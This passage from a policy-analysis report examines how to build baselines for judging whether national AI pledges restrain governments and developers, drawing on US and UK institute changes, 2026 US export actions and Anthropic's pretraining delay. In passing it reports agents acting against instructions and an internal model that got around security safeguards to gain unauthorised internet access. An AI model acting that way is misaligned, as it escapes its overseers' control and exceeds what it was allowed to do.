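| New government wants the policy | No evidence of restraint | Something else ended it, such as a shortage of money |
| New government does not want it | The commitment may be restraining the government, but so may a law or the legislature | The commitment was too weak to hold this government |

A commitment in the bottom right-hand cell may still have delayed the reversal, or might have held a less determined government.

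In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) applied this idea to Article VIII of the IMF charter, the rule against payment restrictions that Simmons and von Stein had argued about. They treated a shift of the executive to the left or right as a change in the state's preferences. Shifts from right to left weakened the article's constraining effect but did not remove it. The study relied on matching, so von Stein's objection about unmeasured differences between governments still applies.

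### The reversals of early 2025

President Donald Trump revoked the main US order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Joe Biden had signed it in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 Biden administration actions that Trump revoked.

No international pledge required Biden's AI order, so its revocation does not directly test whether such pledges restrain governments. The climate orders that Trump revoked are a closer test, because the United States had made a pledge under the Paris Agreement. That pledge did not visibly protect them.

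Revoking an order does not necessarily end the work begun under it. Trump told officials to review such work and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate", so an analyst has to follow each programme separately. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would also rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which extended export controls to model weights. The department explained that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted by Just Security.

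In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. The refusals broke no earlier promise, so they are evidence only of what the two governments wanted, and ambiguous evidence at that. According to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, Britain objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity". Yet a year later it signed the equally vague New Delhi declaration. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes another explanation from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which saw a turn from "safety" towards "national security".

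### Two institutes with new names

That criticism followed the British government's decision, days after the Paris summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promises that the institute's work "won't change". The same announcement drops bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus and adds a team on criminal misuse.

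Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the department would deal with bias, and that the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He also warned that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Computing's conclusion that the institute would give up "the risks of AI" for cybersecurity and crime therefore overstates the change.

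The US institute changed more. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complains that earlier officials used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. Its new duties include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments.

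| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 |
| Legal basis | Part of NIST before and after; a bill to establish it in law was still before Congress in July 2026 | Renamed by ministerial decision; now part of the Cabinet Office |
| Mandate | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; also assesses rival states' AI and opposes foreign regulation | Studies serious security risks; adds criminal misuse, drops bias and free speech |
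| Budget | $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No figure in the announcement |
| Staff | No figure in the announcement | No figure in the announcement |
| Tests | Continued, under agreements with more developers | Continued, including tests of safeguards before release |

The US budget figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) also gives $10 million for 2026, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million, and the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. These estimates differ too much for an analyst to detect a modest cut or increase. The White House's request for 2027 is easier to interpret. It would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's total, excluding projects that Congress had specifically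 added, by 28 per cent. Congress may not approve this, but an administration that wanted to close the centre would be very unlikely to request it.

Testing also continued. The original institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. The total does not show whether testing sped up after the institute was renamed, because NIST does not break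 it down by date.

Commentators disagreed about how much the US renaming mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it a continuation of the core mission, while Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. The evidence favours MacKenzie on testing but Carvao on the centre's purpose, since a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists its focus areas as the spread of AI at home, the adoption of US AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and the protection of US AI from adversaries.

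The US AI safety institute probably survived the change of administration because it still suited the government, not because the United States had declared its support for existing safety institutes at Seoul. The new administration dropped Biden's order and the diffusion rule, which no such declaration covered, but these placed duties on companies, whereas the institute relied on voluntary agreements. The institute was also useful for assessing Chinese models, and Congress was funding it. Lutnick's statement explains the decision entirely by US security and competitiveness, and does not mention the summits.

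Britain is a weak test for a similar reason. The Conservatives hosted the Bletchley summit, and Labour kept the institute after replacing them in July 2024, but Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, plainly valued its work.

### The European Union and the network of institutes

The EU's main commitment on AI is a law, the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, though its duties for developers of general-purpose models were already in force. Amending the Act requires the consent of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. If those duties remain in force after the EU's priorities change, the need for that consent will be a more likely reason than the EU's summit pledges.

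In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) trace the international network of safety institutes to the Bletchley summit. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done. To find out whether the network's conduct changed too, an analyst would have to compare the joint tests its members ran before and after the name change.

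### The American turn of 2026

In 2026 the US government imposed restraint that it had not promised to any other state. The change began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic policy coordinator, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Just Security reports that in May Trump withdrew a draft order hours before the signing ceremony, out of concern that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

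Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Under the signed order, a classified process would measure the models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered.

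The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

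The letter did not contradict the order, because Commerce relied on older export control law. That law may not cover remote use of AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

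The government's motive is also in dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The administration was already in a legal fight with the company, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that outsiders could hardly tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

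On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and both Anthropic models were back by 1 July. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, argues that after the action against Anthropic no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. OpenAI's conduct fits that argument, though the company might have agreed anyway. The government had still not published its framework in October.

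The restraint was real but narrow. It kept at least one leading model from the public for 19 days, but it did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. It also served national aims, because the letter was meant to keep a capability away from foreigners.

No international pledge required any of this. Suppose the United States had promised in Paris in February 2025 to block the release of dangerous models. By July 2026 a reviewer would have recorded that it kept a demanding promise, since the government had cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users. The promise would have seemed to change what the government did, yet the government did the same things without it. Even a drastic action can therefore be business as usual once a government sees its own security at stake.

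The episode also shows how quickly a baseline for AI can go out of date. In early 2025 an analyst would reasonably have forecast that this administration would not restrict American models. That forecast would have been wrong within 18 months, under the same president, as the models became more dangerous.

### Few cases, vague pledges and mixed causes

Grieco and colleagues could use statistics because many states had accepted Article VIII and many later changed government. For AI, the evidence comes mainly from two states, whose leaders watch each other and may have acted for shared reasons. With so few cases, one more reversal, or one more institute that survived against its government's wishes, could change an analyst's conclusion.

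The summit promises were also worded too loosely for anyone to show clearly that a government had broken them. They allowed for national circumstances, and a new government can always say that those have changed. If the United States had closed its institute, its diplomats could still have argued that it had broken no promise. Finland's departure from the landmine treaty was easier to interpret because the treaty defined what members had given up and how they could leave.

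These promises may be non-binding because binding ones are harder to make. IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* observes that US presidents increasingly make non-binding commitments instead of treaties, which need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. A successor can drop such a commitment without anyone else's approval. If AI promises turn out to be fragile, their legal form may be the reason, and the finding would not apply to a pledge written into law.

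Several possible causes also changed between 2023 and 2026. The United States got a new president, AI models became much better at hacking, and the administration fell out with Anthropic, a leading developer. The election is a reasonable explanation for the end of Biden's order, because Trump had campaigned on repealing it and did so on his first day. The cause of the June 2026 letter is less clear. If Commerce treated another company's equally capable model in the same way, hostility to Anthropic would become a less likely explanation. Rozenshtein reported at the time that the government had no plans to do so.

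If a government requested a budget that would abolish its testing institute, then backed down after foreign governments objected, that would be good evidence that a summit promise had restrained it. The American government sought more money in its budget request for 2027, so the request provides no such evidence.

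## Building a baseline for a national AI pledge

Before a government makes an AI pledge, a reviewer can write down what its ministries and developers would probably do without it. A reviewer who waits until afterwards will depend on documents and memories from people who want credit for the result. A change of government can also help test a pledge, but such changes are rare and a reviewer cannot arrange one.

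Building a baseline means choosing a quantity that outsiders can observe, saving a dated record of existing laws and plans, projecting the quantity under several assumptions, and deciding in advance what result would count as restraint.

### Choosing what to measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposals for international AI safety agreements regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in its "systemic risk" category, and Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Reviewers can check compute because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, as *An International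 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out.

A compute limit misses improvements in algorithms and data. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. A commenter on that post notes that the largest ones may have used more. If the United States pledged to review every training run above 10²⁶ operations, it could keep the pledge while many of a leading developer's models went unreviewed.

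Two developers have recently published another measure, their models' pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. An analyst could extend both curves to estimate what the two companies would train without a limit.

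Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems, so a developer could respect the limit while its models improved quickly. Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability.

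The time between completing a model and releasing it shows how long testers could have had, if the developer defines "complete" beforehand. The reviewer also needs to know when internal use began, because a developer can keep a model from the public while its own staff use it to build the next one.

The share of models tested before release is easy to calculate, but it depends on what counts as a test. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of questions can significantly alter a model's results, and that testers cannot certify a model as safe. A pledge should therefore name the tester, the minimum length of the test and the version of the model. The reviewer should also record what the developer did after a bad result.

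Security is harder to observe because publishing the details would help thieves. Outside assessors could grade all developers on one fixed scale and publish only the grades and dates.

A developer can devote more compute to safety without slowing AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among safety research, customers and capability research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful. New capabilities arrive later if the extra compute for safety comes from capability research, but on the same dates as before if it comes from customers. Taking compute from customers may still be worthwhile, since in one version of the model it cut the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 per cent. A government should therefore state whether it is promising slower development or lower risk, because the two need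 different baselines.

To see where the compute comes from, a reviewer needs a full breakdown of compute use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their illustrative disclosure, 64 per cent of the compute goes to capability research, 19 per cent to customers and 4 per cent to other research, and 7 per cent is idle. They admit that the boundary of capability research is hard to define because some safety work also makes models more capable.

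The baseline should cover totals as well as shares, because an activity can grow even as its share falls. If a company's total compute doubled while the share for capability research fell from 64 to 40 per cent, the compute used for that research would still rise by a quarter.

### Saving a dated record

The record should contain the laws in force, bills close to passing, approved budgets, and developers' plans for training, testing and security. Companies are unlikely to show their training plans to foreign governments, but they could deposit the plans with an auditor and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor would open the files when the pledge fell due.

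The record should also include existing promises. OpenAI paused some of its development for two weeks in August 2026, after a cyberattack involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that attack. OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own framework already committed it to pausing development.

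If the US government had pledged in July that its developers would pause when they found such a risk, the August pause would have looked like a result of the pledge to a reviewer without a dated copy of OpenAI's framework. The framework would make a pause without the pledge much more likely, but it would not prove that OpenAI would have paused anyway, because companies have weakened other promises of this kind.

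In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had also asked the US government in a letter to support an international effort to pace AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Anthropic paused training too, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw both companies' pauses as a direct result of the letter. But agents from both companies had also recently taken real-world actions against instructions. The letter, the two sets of incidents and an existing framework were all reasons to expect a pause already, so a reviewer would have had little reason to credit a new government pledge for it.

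Ideally, the record should predate the first talks about a pledge, since governments and companies may start to change course during the talks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A government that pledged slower development in October could not take full credit for a delay at Anthropic in November, because Amodei had already announced the intention.

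### Projecting several baselines

A reviewer would then project the chosen quantity under different assumptions, for example that developers follow their written plans, that recent trends continue, or that AI speeds up its own development.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁶ operations and a government pledges that none will exceed 4 × 10²⁶ for the next two years. If the largest runs would otherwise double in size every year, they would just reach the limit after two years, so the pledge requires no change. If they would double every six months, they would reach 16 × 10²⁶, so the pledge requires keeping them to a quarter of that size. The reviewer should publish both results, because a government could otherwise choose the growth rate that makes its pledge look more demanding.

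The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a range of this kind in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimated when AI would be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers. One method extended developers' own reports of how much AI helps their staff and gave mid-2028. Another kept only the scenarios from the group's main forecasting model that matched recent evidence on the speed of progress, and gave a median of February 2027. Other methods gave dates in between.

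The group's overall forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it can serve as a rough baseline for a pledge to slow AI down. But the methods give dates that differ by about 16 months, so no one could tell from the arrival date alone whether a pledge had delayed AI by a month or two. The methods may also share errors. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited forecasts with median dates from 2028 to 2033 for AI that could automate AI research.

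The reviewer should also define restraint before the results arrive. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, which lets supporters claim benefits that would never appear. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given place. A reviewer could turn this definition into a test by naming the capability and what evidence would show that an AI system had reached it.

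One strict rule would be to report restraint only if the result falls outside the whole published range. A result inside the range would be reported as "no detectable effect" rather than "no effect", because the rule would miss some small but real effects.

### Why AI is harder than emissions

An AI baseline goes out of date much faster than an emissions forecast. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators should revise compute thresholds as often as every couple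 of months, and a baseline may need updating just as often.

Updating the baseline creates an opportunity to manipulate it. To prevent this, the reviewer could publish the formula for updates in advance, with inputs such as chip deliveries and rivals' releases. The baseline would then change with new data, but nobody could change the formula after seeing what the government had done.

Developers keep their strongest models secret for a time, as OpenAI did with Astra, so a company's public releases may reveal little about what it is training, whereas a power station's emissions show how much coal it burns. Few countries have more than a handful of frontier developers, so one company's decision can change a national total.

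What developers would do without a pledge depends partly on their rivals. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. If a US pledge delayed American models by six months and Chinese models by three, an analyst who used China as the comparison would find an effect of only three months. If Chinese companies instead sped up to exploit the delay, the same comparison would exaggerate the effect.

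The baseline also depends on what a government believes about its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which gives the country room to slow down. A government that accepted Parrack's argument might slow its developers without any pledge, but one worried about a six-month lead probably would not.

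A shortage of chips or electricity can look like restraint because it makes a developer train less, just as a recession cuts emissions. Larsen and Dean would report idle compute separately, including spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in service. Idle chips are evidence of restraint only if the developer had the electricity and staff to use them. If chip deliveries fall by 30 per cent after the pledge, the baseline for training should usually fall too.

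### An invented example: testing before release

Suppose a country's developers are expected to release ten frontier models next year, and under existing plans a public institute would test eight of them before release. The government pledges that the institute will test nine, and it does. Compliance is 100 per cent, but the pledge has added only one model to those tested. If testing all ten would be best, the effectiveness score that Helm and Sprinz used for sulphur is (9 − 8) ÷ (10 − 8), or 0.5.

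The reviewer cannot be sure that the baseline was eight.

| Models the institute would have tested anyway | Compliance | Effect | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 2 models | 0.67 |
| 8 | 100% | 1 model | 0.5 |
| 9 | 100% | 0 models | 0 |

If the published range was seven to nine tests, a reviewer applying the strict rule would report full compliance and no detectable effect, because only ten tests would count as restraint.

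Chance adds further doubt. If each of ten releases a year had an 80 per cent chance of a test without the pledge, independently of the others, the institute would test an average of eight models a year, but nine or ten in about 38 per cent of years.

A pledge worded as a number of tests can also be kept without extra work. If developers released twelve models instead of ten, the institute would run 9.6 tests at its usual rate, so the government could keep a promise to test nine while doing less than it would have done anyway. It could also test more models by spending less time on each. Eight four-week tests take 32 weeks in total, but nine three-week tests take only 27.

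### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave two main reasons, which were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January.

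Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. By contrast, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. A delay that follows an incident is more likely to have happened without any outside commitment, so OpenAI's would be weaker evidence that a pledge made earlier in the year had caused the delay.

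No government pledge required Anthropic's announced six-week delay, but the case shows that restraint can have a much smaller effect than its announced length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

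The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay and that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. If researchers use the time to find better methods, the model should be delayed by much less than six weeks. For example, if a run would have taken twelve weeks but the new methods let the company reach the same capability in seven, the model would arrive one week late instead of six.

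Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A median also hides how much the outcome varies between scenarios.

Delay is only one possible benefit. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal, the six weeks may reduce risk even if they barely delay dangerous capabilities. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. An estimate that assumes capability research continues at its usual speed would leave out the effect of that move.

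Rivals may also respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread because other companies compete for the same staff and customers. The total effect could exceed two to three days if OpenAI followed with a longer delay, but it could be smaller if OpenAI used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic.

Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the effect on timing is zero. An analyst who put the chance of this at 30 per cent would reduce an estimate of 2.5 days to about 1.8. A training schedule from before the decision would be much better evidence than Amodei's public statement. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees', and they might be able to check such a schedule.

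Other proposals for slowing AI look more effective in the same group's forecasts.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capability research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| A 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
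| A 15% cap on the share of compute for capability research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

Anthropic will try the 14-day wait as an experiment, while Lifland's estimate assumes that developers apply it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. A two-week wait repeated after every model can therefore matter more than a single six-week wait before one model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that waiting periods have little effect because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from one group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

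A government could turn Anthropic's decision into a pledge by promising that its developers would start no new frontier pretraining for six weeks. It could then report six weeks of restraint with perfect compliance. To estimate the pledge's effect, a reviewer would need to know which runs the developers had planned for those weeks and how they used their chips and researchers instead.

### Evidence of restraint and relabelling

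As with carbon offsets, dated plans are usually the best evidence of whether an action is new. The evidence below covers what a government and its developers did after the government chose its target, unlike the signs of under-pledging, which concern how it made that choice.

| What the reviewer examines | Evidence for restraint | Evidence for relabelling | Ambiguous signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A developer cancels a run it had planned before the pledge, although it has the chips and power | The limit is above every run in the developer's earlier plans | Training falls during a chip or power shortage |
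| Timing | A developer keeps a finished model out of both public release and its own research for longer than it had planned | The new waiting period matches the developer's usual interval | The public release is late, but staff use the model in the meantime |
| Testing | Testers find a problem, and the developer withholds or changes a model it was about to release | The government counts tests that were already in the institute's work plan | Testers examine more models but spend less time on each |
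| Security | A developer postpones training until assessors confirm a standard it had not planned to meet | An earlier budget had already paid for the improvement | Security improves soon after a theft or cyberattack |
| Safety spending | The total compute for capability research falls below the baseline as safety research grows | Managers reclassify existing work as safety research | The share for safety rises while capability research also grows |
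| Reasons for the decision | Private documents show officials or managers rejecting a measure before the pledge and accepting it because of the pledge | Documents from before the pledge had already approved the measure | Public statements credit the pledge, but no internal records are available |
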